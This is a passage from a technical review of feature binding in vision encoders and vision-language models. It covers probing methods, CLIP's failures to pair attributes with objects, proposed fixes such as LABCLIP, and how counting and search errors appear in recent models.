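A powerful enough probe might combine the features itself. This is less of a concern for a single vector, because the additive proof shows that no decoder can recover the pairing from a plain sum. A quadratic probe can multiply the reading for red by the reading for square, but the product would be the same whichever shape was red. So a probe that recovers the pairing from the summary token can't have created it.

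An attention probe on the spatial tokens can compute a conjunction itself, even if the network only kept the features in the same place. Suppose that every token is a plain sum of the colour and shape at its location, and that the probe gives a token one point for red and one for square. A token on a red square scores 2, while tokens on a red circle or a blue square score 1. The probe can then detect the red square by giving enough extra weight to the highest score. Huang and colleagues found that when an object was present, the highest attention score almost always fell on its patch, which would happen whether the tokens were plain sums or already contained bound features. They tested only pretrained networks. Running the same probe on raw image patches or on an untrained transformer would show how much of the 94 per cent depends on what the network has learned.

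Language model researchers have long debated a similar problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

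A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra layer barely improved part-of-speech accuracy but made the probe much better at memorising words. Reducing that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points.

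Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea behind this test. They argue that the best probe for estimating information is the one with the lowest loss, because it gives the tightest bound, and they see no difference between learning the task and finding the information in the vectors. Most of the disagreement disappears if we separate how much information is present from how easily it can be read. A powerful probe is better for estimating how much is present, but its success is weaker evidence that anything else could easily use it.

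Selectivity also doesn't fully isolate the probe's contribution. Performance on a control task depends on the representation as well as on the probe, because some vectors make it easier to tell which word they stand for. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the probes received vectors from a randomly initialised model. This complicates the interpretation in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research that takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

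A control task for binding needs a different design, because memorising whole scenes would not help a ColorShape probe whose test set contains no object code from training. One could take all scenes with the same feature code, shuffle which vector goes with which object code, and retrain the probe. This would keep the features but destroy the pairing, so anything the probe still recovered would come from the features, the earlier labels or the rules for generating scenes.

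### Which patches belong together

Another approach tests whether a network groups the parts of an object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Yihao Li and colleagues used probes to classify whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would be correct for 72.6 per cent of the pairs. The best quadratic probe reached 90.2 per cent on DINOv2-Large, 82.9 per cent on CLIP, and only 76.3 per cent on MAE, a transformer trained to fill in missing parts of images. Since these models all divide images into patches, training seems to matter more than architecture.

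Quadratic probes did much better than linear ones, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that the network encodes the relation quadratically. But their linear probe adds up one score for each patch, and no such sum can detect whether two objects are the same. For two objects A and B, the scores of the pairs A–A and B–B add up to twice the score of A–B, so they can't both be above a threshold if A–B is below it. The linear probe would fail with any code, so its failure is not evidence about the code this network uses.

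The high accuracy also hides a strong effect of distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used similar probes and looked only at pairs from the same object. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the probe gave "same object" an average probability of 0.74 for patches less than three steps apart on the grid. For the largest objects, this fell to 0.50 at the greatest distances. The curves were similar for objects of different sizes, so large objects seem harder mainly because they contain more distant pairs. Singal considers some decline unsurprising, since neighbouring patches tend to look alike.

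The probes were also worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two cars, than two of different classes. The gap was 12 to 13 percentage points, and it remained after Singal matched the pairs for distance or for object size. Simply comparing the similarity of the patch vectors produced only about half that gap. The "same object" signal therefore partly reflects whether the objects are of the same kind. This is a problem for binding because confusion is most likely in scenes with several similar objects.

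Occlusion had no clear effect on grouping when Singal compared objects of similar size. Partly hidden objects had seemed easier to group before this comparison, but they also tended to be larger. This doesn't conflict with the CLEVR result, because Singal tested whether the visible patches of an object can be grouped together, while Huang and colleagues tested whether a pooled vector records which features each object has.

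Knowing that two patches belong to the same object does not reveal the object's colour or shape, even if the patches are grouped perfectly. However, a system that can also read each patch's features could combine them with the grouping.

Li and colleagues altered the signal their probe reads, which most probing research does not do. At one layer of DINOv2, they took the part of each token that the probe uses to group patches and shuffled it among the tokens. They then retrained the layers that divide the image into labelled regions. The score for separating individual objects, a standard measure of overlap with the correct regions, fell from 35.1 to 28.2. When they instead replaced that part of each token with its average across the object the token belonged to, the score rose to 37.0. Shuffling also increased the loss on DINOv2's original training task from 0.618 to 0.675.

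These results suggest that the altered part of the vectors matters for performance, but Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown a causal link between binding and performance. That part may also contain other information, such as position or texture. Shuffling an equally large but unrelated part of the vectors would help show whether the damage is specific to binding.

### Angles between subspaces

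*The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, a 2025 workshop paper by Huang, Li and colleagues, proposes measuring binding geometrically, with a score based on the principal angles between the subspaces for different concepts. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen.

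Whether such angles reveal binding depends on which subspaces one compares. In the three-unit code from earlier, with activities c, s and δcs, changing the colour moves the vector along (1, 0, δ) among squares and along (1, 0, −δ) among circles. The angle between these directions is 0° for a purely additive code, about 53° at δ = 0.5 and 90° at δ = 1, so it grows with the interaction. But if one first averages over the other feature, the colour direction is (1, 0, 0) and the shape direction is (0, 1, 0). The angle between those is 90° for every δ, so it doesn't depend on the interaction. Even an angle that grows with the interaction doesn't measure how large the interaction is relative to the noise.

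The workshop paper uses this score alongside a set of image pairs for testing behaviour. The images in each pair contain the same features but combine them into different objects, which rules out any solution based on a bag of features. No geometric score can rule out such solutions by itself.

Geometric scores in general call for some caution. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, tested 26 image encoders on a matching task. An encoder matched a picture of shapes correctly if the closest embedding was that of a picture with the same arrangement in different colours. Common measures of how evenly embeddings spread out were almost uncorrelated with accuracy (r between 0.02 and 0.11).

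A measure of sensitivity, which estimates how many independent directions the embedding moves in when the input changes slightly, did better (r = 0.69). Many of the 26 encoders belong to the same few families, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 26 unrelated encoders. Chung and Kim also did not test principal angles, and their result is a reason for caution about such scores but does not refute them.

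Their task also shows how much an encoder's performance depends on the readout. The CLIP models scored between 12.6 and 13.8 per cent, well below DINOv2-Large at 23.8 per cent, but in the ColorShape experiment CLIP had more conditional binding information than DINOv2. The tasks differ, since Chung and Kim's pairs shapes with positions and ColorShape pairs shapes with colours, but so do the readouts. Chung and Kim compared embeddings directly by their similarity, whereas Huang and colleagues trained probes to find the relevant information.

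### Comparing features and conjunctions in the brain

Neuroscientists have developed a measure that needs no estimate of entropy. In *Feature-coding transitions to conjunction-coding with progression through human visual cortex*, Cowell, Leger and Serences (2017) showed eight volunteers 16 patterns built from four features with two possible values each. The features were the outline and stripe fineness of the left side and of the right side. For each brain region, the researchers trained four classifiers to identify the features and a fifth to identify which of the 16 patterns was shown.

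If a region encodes only separate features, identifying the pattern should require getting all four features right. Cowell and colleagues therefore scored each feature on each trial as 1 for correct or 0 for wrong, then multiplied the four scores to predict the accuracy for whole patterns. Their index is the natural logarithm of the ratio of actual to predicted accuracy. It is positive if the region contains more information about whole patterns than the features explain.

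In the primary visual cortex, the feature classifiers were right 82 per cent of the time on average. If their errors were independent, together they would identify the whole pattern about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for guessing. Measured accuracy for whole patterns was lower than predicted this way in early visual areas, but higher in some areas of the inferior temporal and parietal cortex. Cowell and colleagues infer a shift from coding features to coding conjunctions.

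This index measures a balance, so a negative value does not rule out interactions. That may be why Taylor and Xu found interactions between colour and orientation in early visual areas. The pattern classifier is also at a disadvantage because it is trained on only an eighth as many examples per category as each feature classifier.

More importantly, the volunteers saw one pattern at a time, so features from different patterns could not be mispaired. The index can detect an interaction, which a code needs to bind features in a single vector, but it cannot show whether the code keeps two objects separate. Taylor and Xu's alternating spirals come closer to testing binding because both conditions contain the same features.

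### What a sound test needs

A convincing test would use scenes of several objects that differ in at least two features. It would compare scenes that contain the same features in different pairings, and balance location and size so that neither predicts the pairing. ColorShape meets most of these conditions on average, since it has 18 objects per image and random locations. However, its conditional measure subtracts the contribution of the individual features instead of holding the features constant across scenes.

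ColorShape does not hold out any conjunctions. The test scenes are new, but every probe has been trained on many examples of its own conjunction, so a code with a separate unit for each conjunction would pass. The probe with shared weights could provide a stricter test if the red-square probe were left out of training, then assembled from the weights for red learned from other shapes and the weights for square learned from other colours. If the assembled probe detected red squares, that would mean the network encodes them in the same way as other combinations.

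To show that a model uses the pairing, an experimenter also has to intervene. Suppose a model answers questions about a red square and a blue circle. The experimenter replaces the part of its activations that seems to carry the pairing with the same part from a scene with a red circle and a blue square. The model's answer about the square's color should change from red to blue, but its answers about whether the scene contains something red or something square should stay the same. An equally large change elsewhere in the activations should not have this effect.

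## Binding in CLIP's image and text embeddings

In the ColorShape experiment, trained probes recovered about half of the pairing from CLIP's image vectors. CLIP itself scores how well a picture fits a caption by comparing their summary vectors, without such a probe, and the score can fail to reflect a pairing that both vectors contain.

### How CLIP compares a picture with a caption

An image encoder turns the picture into a vector i, and a separate text encoder turns the caption into a vector t with the same number of entries. The score is their cosine similarity:

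cos(i, t) = ⟨i, t⟩ / (‖i‖‖t‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. CLIP trains on batches of pictures with their captions. Training adjusts the image and text encoders so that each picture's embedding has a higher cosine similarity with its own caption's embedding than with those of the other captions in the batch.

Let i₁ and t₁ be the vectors for a picture and a caption of a red square and a blue circle, and i₂ and t₂ those for a red circle and a blue square, all rescaled to length one. CLIP picks the right caption for both pictures if ⟨i₁, t₁⟩ > ⟨i₁, t₂⟩ and ⟨i₂, t₂⟩ > ⟨i₂, t₁⟩. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives a condition that CLIP has to meet:

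⟨i₁ − i₂, t₁ − t₂⟩ > 0

The change from one picture's embedding to the other's must point in roughly the same direction as the change from one caption's embedding to the other's. If either encoder produces a bag of features, its change is zero and CLIP fails. CLIP also fails if both encoders preserve the pairing but the two changes are perpendicular.

The early tests could not distinguish these failures. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues likened CLIP to a bag of words after testing whether it could pick a photograph's caption over a version with the words rearranged. When the rearrangement swapped attributes, CLIP chose correctly about 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In 2024, Martha Lewis and colleagues trained CLIP further on scenes of two coloured solids, leaving out some combinations, such as brown cubes. Its accuracy on the omitted combinations was 0.25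 per cent. This is far below chance, so the model must have consistently chosen wrong captions, perhaps because they named combinations that had appeared in training.

### The pairing is in both embeddings

In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh examined CLIP's image and text encoders separately. They first confirmed that CLIP performs near chance when choosing between two captions that differ only in which colour goes with which object. It picked the caption that matched the picture 56 per cent of the time on CLEVR scenes and 50 per cent on PUG:SPARE, a set of realistic renderings of two coloured animals.

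They then trained a linear probe for each kind of object to classify its colour as one of eight. On PUG:SPARE, the probes were correct 95 per cent of the time for image embeddings and nearly always for text embeddings. No two-object combination in the test set had appeared in training, although each coloured animal could have appeared with a different partner. PUG:SPARE also varies which colours appear on which side. An older version always put blue animals on the left and red ones on the right, so a probe could have used position to predict colour.

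The paper compares these results with the 12 per cent expected from guessing among eight colours. A better baseline is 50 per cent, the accuracy possible with an embedding that encodes both colours but not which animal has which. Accuracy with CLIP's embeddings is clearly above this baseline.

As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues also trained new encoders on CLEVR to report only which colours were present. Probes on these embeddings scored 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for text, which they take to confirm that bag-of-words models lack the structure needed for binding. But the two colours in these scenes match one time in eight, so probes on a true bag of features could score only about 56 per cent. The control encoders must have kept some of the pairing even though their training did not reward it, so they were not true bags of features.

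A further experiment uses a visual search task. Each picture contains green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contain one red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere with over 80 per cent accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while matching pictures with captions stayed at chance. The classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence of binding than it seems, because a linear classifier could also solve the task from a plain sum of feature vectors. Such a sum counts features, and the number of spheres minus the number of green objects is 0 without the red sphere and 1 with it.

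If the image and text embeddings both encode the pairing but in different directions, a linear map might align them. Koishigarina and colleagues kept CLIP fixed and trained one matrix, A, to score matches as ⟨i, At⟩, where i is the image embedding and t is the text embedding. The training included captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. They call the result LABCLIP.

| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP |
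|---|---|---|
| Right or swapped caption, CLEVR | 58% | 95% |
| Right or swapped caption, PUG:SPARE | 50% | 94% |
| Swapped attributes in photographs | 63% | 69% |
| Naming the object in ImageNet photographs | 56% | 46% |

In the top two rows, the matrix almost fixes the matching of images to captions. The matrix receives only the finished text embedding, so that embedding must already contain the pairing of attributes with objects. The improvement on photographs is much smaller, and LABCLIP gets worse at naming single objects.

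Koishigarina and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training does not push the image and text encoders to align their representations of which attribute belongs to which object. This is plausible, since a batch of captions from the web will rarely contain both "a red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle", so matching individual words is usually enough to find the right caption. With batches drawn from the small synthetic datasets, where near-swaps are common, the matrix reached 90 to 95 per cent even without deliberately swapped captions.

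But LABCLIP also failed on the combinations that Lewis and colleagues had left out, with an accuracy of 1.29 per cent. The matrix apparently learned to align familiar objects without learning a rule for combining colour and shape that would cover new ones.

### Scenes as sums of objects

Uselis and colleagues (2026) asked how the two encoders build their vectors. Under their strict criterion for object recognition, described earlier, every object in a scene must score higher than any absent object. For example, if a scene contains a red square that scores 0.30 and a blue circle that scores 0.22, the model fails if an absent red circle scores 0.25, because that is higher than the blue circle's score. Binding also requires a model to meet the corresponding criterion for features.

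They first tested whether the vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. To estimate the vector for a red cube, they averaged the embeddings of all scenes containing one. They then added the vectors for the two objects in a scene and measured R², the share of the variation among scene embeddings that these sums reproduce. In a second version, they averaged separately for each of the two positions an object could have.

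| Encoder | Objects | Objects, by position | Features | Features, by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, images (PUG:SPARE) | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Untrained, text | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Untrained, images | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

The sums reproduce most of the variation, and for CLIP they are also precise enough to identify scenes. When the sums used position-specific averages, the closest embedding belonged to the right scene 97 per cent of the time for text and 93 per cent for PUG:SPARE images.

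The figure of 71 per cent for sums of feature vectors in CLIP's image embeddings comes from the version in which the vectors depend on position. In that version, adding "red on the left" to "square on the left" can already record that the square is red. With one vector per feature, the figure is only 30 per cent, so a plain bag of features describes CLIP's image embeddings much less well than the 71 per cent suggests.

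If a scene's embedding is the sum of its objects' vectors, adding and subtracting those vectors should edit the scene. Uselis and colleagues subtracted the vector for one object, added the vector for the same object in another colour, and looked for the real scene with the closest embedding. On CLEVR, this found the intended scene almost every time when the two objects had no feature in common. When they shared a colour or a shape, the success rate fell to 38 per cent, so the sum is only an approximation.

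### Removing the feature vectors

Uselis and colleagues next subtracted either the feature vectors or the object vectors of each scene from its embedding, then trained new linear probes on what was left.

| | CLIP text: features | CLIP text: objects | CLIP images: features | CLIP images: objects | Untrained images: features | Untrained images: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
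| Feature vectors removed | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Object vectors removed | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Subtracting the feature vectors from CLIP's image embeddings left probes hardly able to read the features, but they still recognised the objects in 85 per cent of the scenes. Subtracting the vectors of randomly chosen features or objects reduced the probes' accuracy far less.

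The feature information is still there, since anyone who knows the objects also knows their features, but a linear probe can no longer read it. A decoder that first identified the object could still name its colour. Suppose only the product unit from the earlier proof were left, which is +1 for a red square or a blue circle and −1 for a red circle or a blue square. Among single objects, its average is 0 for both red and blue ones, so a linear probe for red cannot use it.

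Much of the drop in feature decoding follows from how the experimenters estimated the vectors, because subtracting the average embedding for each feature removes the difference in averages that a linear probe relies on. The same is true of removing the objects. The 85 per cent result is more informative because it shows that most of the information the object probes use is in the part of the embedding that isn't a sum of feature vectors. This explains why Koishigarina and colleagues' probes succeeded.

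The test doesn't show that CLIP learned this structure in training, because the untrained image encoder shows the same pattern, with object recognition falling only from 0.71 to 0.66. A network with random weights already mixes its inputs non-linearly, which produces interaction terms. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain, because in another set of results in the same paper, for PUG:SPARE, CLIP's object recognition falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

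### The binding function

Uselis and colleagues look for the reason CLIP's image and text embeddings don't match, even though both contain the objects, in what they call the binding function. This function takes the list of objects in a scene and returns the scene's embedding. CLIP has one binding function for images and another for text, and the embeddings can match only if the two functions agree.

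They argue that whether the two encoders agree on new objects depends on how simple their functions are. Suppose each encoder combines colour and shape by one rule that it applies to every object. Few simple rules fit the training data, so the two encoders will probably learn compatible ones, which will also agree on new objects. But if each encoder has a separate, arbitrary vector for every combination, we can't infer how they represent red circles from how they represent red squares and blue circles.

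To test for a simple rule, they trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of each object's features. They trained it on scenes made from 10 to 90 per cent of the possible objects and tested it on scenes made only from the others. They judged the predicted embeddings by whether linear probes trained on CLIP's real embeddings could read them.

| Embeddings | Features recognised | Objects recognised |
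|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 97% | 17% |
| DINOv2, images | 100% | 10% |
| CLIP, text | 100% | 21% |

These are the best results from a range of network sizes and amounts of training data. Two other methods based on decision trees did no better. The small network could predict which features a probe would find in the embedding of a new scene, but it could rarely predict which objects the probe would find. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's binding function is complex and specific to each combination, which "may explain" the failure in matching.

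The explanation fits LABCLIP's success with familiar objects and its failure with new ones. It explains the ordinary failure less directly, because CLIP has presumably seen plenty of red cubes, and two arbitrary codes could still match on those if training had required it. The lack of swapped captions in training seems enough to explain that failure. The test itself is also limited, because CLEVR has only 24 kinds of object and PUG:SPARE has 96, which leaves few examples from which to learn a rule. The text test still failed with more combinations, so the small number of examples can't be the whole reason.

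The result for DINOv2 is compatible with that of Huang and colleagues' quadratic probe, which recovered much of the pairing with one set of weights for red and another for square. They trained the probe on examples of every conjunction, so it shows that familiar objects can be decoded from the embedding using products. Uselis and colleagues tested whether a rule can predict the embeddings of objects with unfamiliar conjunctions.

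### Models that learn to bind

Uselis and colleagues then trained pairs of encoders from scratch to test whether the cosine comparison itself prevents binding. One encoder received a scene with one or two objects, and the other received a query, either a single feature or a whole object. Both were transformers with about 20 million parameters. As in CLIP, each encoder produced one vector, and the score was the cosine similarity between the two. Unlike CLIP, the models were trained to match whole objects, and the wrong answers included objects made by swapping features.

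The experimenters varied the share of possible objects that appeared in training and built the test scenes only from the rest. With 400 possible objects, object recognition became accurate once training covered about half of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30 per cent was enough. In the largest setting, 125,000 objects with three features each, accuracy rose from below chance at 30 per cent coverage to nearly perfect at 40 per cent. Feature recognition generalised at much lower coverage.

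In these experiments, each scene was a sequence of symbols with markers for the beginning and end of each object. The markers showed which features belonged together, so the encoder only had to preserve this grouping in a single vector. A second set of models took pictures of squares with coloured borders as input, which removed much of this advantage. Their binding functions were also easy to predict for new objects, even with visual noise and overlapping squares.

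The small prediction network, which had failed on CLIP, worked well on the models that generalised. So did the formulas with products mentioned earlier. The best one added the feature vectors of both objects to a product of four further vectors. For a red square followed by a blue circle, the product was

v₁(red) × v₁(square) × v₂(blue) × v₂(circle)

where × multiplies the vectors entry by entry and the subscripts stand for the first and second object. The formula is related to tensor products and other multiplicative codes, but it multiplies across objects as well as within them, so the result is not a sum of object vectors. Across about 500 models, those that recognised new objects best were also the ones this formula predicted best. Some of that correlation is to be expected, since a formula can hardly predict recognisable embeddings for new objects if the model doesn't produce any. When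 fitted to CLIP and DINOv2, the formula recovered the features but almost none of the new objects.

Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled scenes are synthetic and that they call the function "complex" only because the predictors they tried could not learn it. Another kind of predictor might find a regularity in CLIP that theirs missed.

### Does recognising features prevent recognising objects?

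CLIP represents pictures and captions as vectors of length one and compares them by cosine similarity. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that no system that does this can both represent the basic content of pictures and bind attributes to objects.

The analysis starts from conditions that a good embedding should meet. A picture of a car and a ball should be closer to the word "car" than to the name of anything absent. The embeddings of two cars in different colours should be more similar than those of two different kinds of object. For binding, a picture of a red car should be closer to "red" than a picture of a black car is, and a picture of a red car with a black ball must have a different vector from a picture of a black car with a red ball.

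The proof has two steps. In the first, Kang and colleagues look for the best vector for a picture of a car and a ball, meaning the one most similar to the vectors for "car" and "ball" and least similar to those for all other objects. If the vectors for all objects add up to roughly zero, the best choice points in the direction of car + ball. In the second, they write a red car as the car vector, slightly shortened, plus a change caused by the colour. They then assume that this change is simply a multiple of the text vector for "red", and that red has the same multiple for balls. The vector for a red car and a black ball is then proportional to

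(1 − δ)(car + ball) + p·red + q·black

where δ is a small number and p and q are the weights of the colours. A black car and a red ball have the same vector. This is the earlier proof about sums of feature vectors, and it is correct for embeddings of this form.

But the conditions don't force an embedding to have this form. They require the change to point partly towards "red", and Kang and colleagues themselves call it a strong assumption that it points nowhere else. A small example shows how much depends on this. Give every object, every colour and every combination its own perpendicular direction. Let the vector for a red car be

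car + ½ red + ½ red-and-car

and add up the vectors of the objects in a scene, then rescale the result to length one. The similarity between a red car and a black car is 0.67, compared with 0.17 between a red car and a red ball. A red car is closer to "red" than a black car is. The two scenes with swapped colours have a similarity of 0.83, while a caption encoded in the same way matches its own scene with a similarity of 1. All the conditions for content and attribute binding hold together.

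Kang and colleagues tested the case where the colour also adds a random vector, and found that the similarity between the swapped scenes stayed close to 1. However, their condition only requires the similarity to be below 1, and a learned interaction need not be small or random.

Their proof therefore rules out binding in embeddings where a colour only adds its own vector. The models that Uselis and colleagues trained are counterexamples to the broader claim, since they recognise both features and objects with the same kind of vectors and the same cosine score. Another counterexample is the fully fine-tuned CLIP that Koishigarina and colleagues used for comparison, which chose the right caption almost every time on their synthetic datasets. LABCLIP is also hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' statement that just re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't provide the missing properties.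 When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP themselves, its accuracy stayed near chance, but they report this for tests of spatial relations, not of attributes.

These counterexamples don't show that a single vector can bind features reliably in ordinary photographs, with many objects and thousands of possible features. They also don't address Kang and colleagues' separate arguments about spatial relations and negation. The general trade-off between reusable features and separate codes may well make binding resource-intensive at that scale, but it doesn't make it impossible.

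Kang and colleagues' practical remedy is to compare every token of the caption with every patch of the picture, instead of comparing a single vector for each. A small convolutional network then computes the score from the resulting grid of similarities. The grid preserves location, so the network can link "red" and "car" through the patches they match. This method raised accuracy on Lewis and colleagues' binding test from 20 to 40 per cent, where guessing gives 25. However, the network has to process a new grid for every pair of picture and caption, whereas CLIP needs only an inner product.

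## Binding errors in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and produces a text answer. In open models such as Qwen2.5-VL, an image encoder passes a grid of spatial tokens to a language model, which processes them together with the words of the question. The grid can preserve which features belong together through their location, but the language model still has to select the right part of the grid and extract the features there, and it can mix up objects when it does.

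### Four tasks with several objects

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) proposed that binding explains why models that could describe complicated photographs failed at simple tasks such as counting. They tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

The first task was visual search. When the target was a green circle among red circles, every model was always right, even with 50 distractors. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90 per cent with five objects and fell substantially in larger displays. The number of objects alone can't explain this drop, because the easy displays had just as many. A model could also succeed by counting features exactly instead of binding them, as in the red-sphere task used with CLIP, so the models that failed could do neither reliably.

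In the counting task, accuracy was very high for up to five objects and dropped sharply with six or more. It was highest when all the objects differed in colour and shape and lowest when they were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects. But in a picture of identical red squares, every pairing of colour with shape is correct, so counting errors must come from failing to keep the objects apart, which is a broader problem than mispairing features.

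The third task was to list the colour and shape of every object in a scene. Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of binding errors by counting feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that confuses their features might list a yellow X.

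If no two objects are identical, an object that shares its colour with m others and its shape with n others is the middle member of m × n triplets. Nine objects with nine different colours and nine different shapes therefore form no triplets. If nine objects instead combine three colours and three shapes in every possible way, each shares its colour with two others and its shape with two others, so they form 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 triplets. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets, and also in scenes with more objects.

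This is better evidence of binding errors than the counting results, but it is indirect. Campbell and colleagues measured errors by edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct the model's list. Omitting an object increases this distance, just as mispairing a colour does. Scenes with many triplets also tend to have fewer colours and shapes, so their objects are easier to confuse in other ways.

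In the last task, a visual analogy, the model had to choose which of two pairs of objects had the same relations as a third pair, for example the same shape but different colours. Showing each pair in a separate image, rather than all in one, raised GPT-4v's accuracy from 91 to 99 per cent on the analogies and from 85 to 100 per cent on listing all the features. Gemini's results fit the binding explanation less well. Gemini listed the features perfectly even when all the pairs were in one image, but it solved only 56 per cent of the analogies, and 60 per cent with separate images.

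Campbell and colleagues also argue that binding errors imply compositional codes, because objects with dedicated conjunctive codes would not interfere with one another. This is true if every conjunction has its own unit. But scenes can also be confused when a code represents many conjunctions with a few units, as Thorpe's dense code does. Errors in which objects exchange features are therefore better evidence that the same feature codes are reused across objects than a general decline in accuracy is.

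### How newer models do

Newer models have largely overcome the problem with visual search, at least in simple displays. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models whether a display contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o and o4-mini were close to chance, at 50 and 54 per cent accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 90 per cent without reasoning and 98 per cent with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also reached 98 per cent. Each figure comes from only 50 displays.

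When the target was present, GPT-5.5 produced about five more reasoning tokens for each additional letter, which may mean it worked through the letters in sequence. Opus 4.8 typically used about five tokens in total, so written reasoning can't explain its success.

Nearly all the errors were misses, but a model that combined the red of an L with the shape of a black T would probably report a red T that wasn't there. The weaker models may instead have answered "no" when they couldn't tell.

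False alarms were more common in a study of three lightweight models that answered without reasoning. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, showed displays of up to 256 items to these models and to 1,250 people. When the largest displays of yellow circles and blue squares contained no yellow square, the models reported one more than half the time. Adding blue circles made the task harder for the models but not for people.

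Similarity to the target can't explain the added difficulty, because a blue circle shares neither color nor shape with a yellow square. Triplets might explain it. A blue square, a blue circle and a yellow circle form a triplet, and the combination they leave out is the target, a yellow square. The models did tend to answer "present" in these displays. But they mostly missed the target in 3D scenes whose distractors included textured yellow cubes, although those scenes also contained triplets. Across 18 conditions, the models' error rates correlated with people's (ρ = 0.82), which suggests that similar displays are hard for both, though not necessarily for the same reason.

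Models now differ widely in how well they count. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) estimated the largest number of dots that each of nine models could count with at least 80 per cent accuracy. The estimates ranged from 3 for Grok 4.20 to 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In photographs of 8 to 80 objects, the best model gave the exact count only 52 per cent of the time.

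A vision-language model can give the wrong count even when it has registered the objects. In a synthetic test, *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could recover the true count for scenes with 50 or more objects, although the model's answers were wrong. The language model didn't use the count information correctly.

Recent models still often fail on visual tasks that involve scenes with many parts. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96 per cent. Many of these problems involve counting tangled loops or matching silhouettes, so they test much more than binding. On the visual reasoning puzzles in *VRIQ* (2026), three frontier models averaged 53 per cent and 17 other models averaged 27 per cent. Neither result measures how often the models failed because they mispaired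 features.

### What single-object similarity can show

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for compositional codes inside open models. They made images each showing one coloured letter shape, using four colours and four shapes, and placed each of the 16 combinations at 81 positions. For each combination, they averaged the embedding of the patch containing the object over the positions, then measured how similar the 16 averages were to one another.

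If colours and shapes have reusable codes, two objects that share one feature should be moderately similar. If every conjunction has its own unrelated code, only identical objects should be similar. The table shows how well each pattern correlates with the measured similarities. The last two rows are calculated for ideal codes and include each object's similarity to itself. The first, compositional pattern assigns a similarity of ½ to objects that share one feature.

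| Model or code | Compositional pattern | Conjunctive pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Sum of feature vectors | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Features alongside their products, in equal blocks | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Qwen2.5-VL's code has a correlation of 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, but so would a pure sum of feature vectors, because its pattern matches the conjunctive one for identical objects and for objects with no features in common. The correlation therefore does not suggest that the model's code is partly conjunctive.

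The result is good evidence that the model reuses feature codes, but not that it fails to bind them. The code in the last row records every pairing, yet it fits the compositional pattern even better than Qwen2.5-VL does. Each picture also shows only one object, so its features could not be mispaired with another object's, and averaging over positions removes much of the information that could link features through location.

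Haputhanthri and colleagues next measured attention in scenes with one target and 49 distractors. Qwen2.5-VL attended more to distractors that shared a feature with the target than to those that shared none. They conclude that binding errors come from interference between compositional representations. This is plausible, but the model might also attend more to similar objects in a successful search, before ruling them out, so the result does not show that this attention pattern caused the wrong answers.

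### Linking features through location

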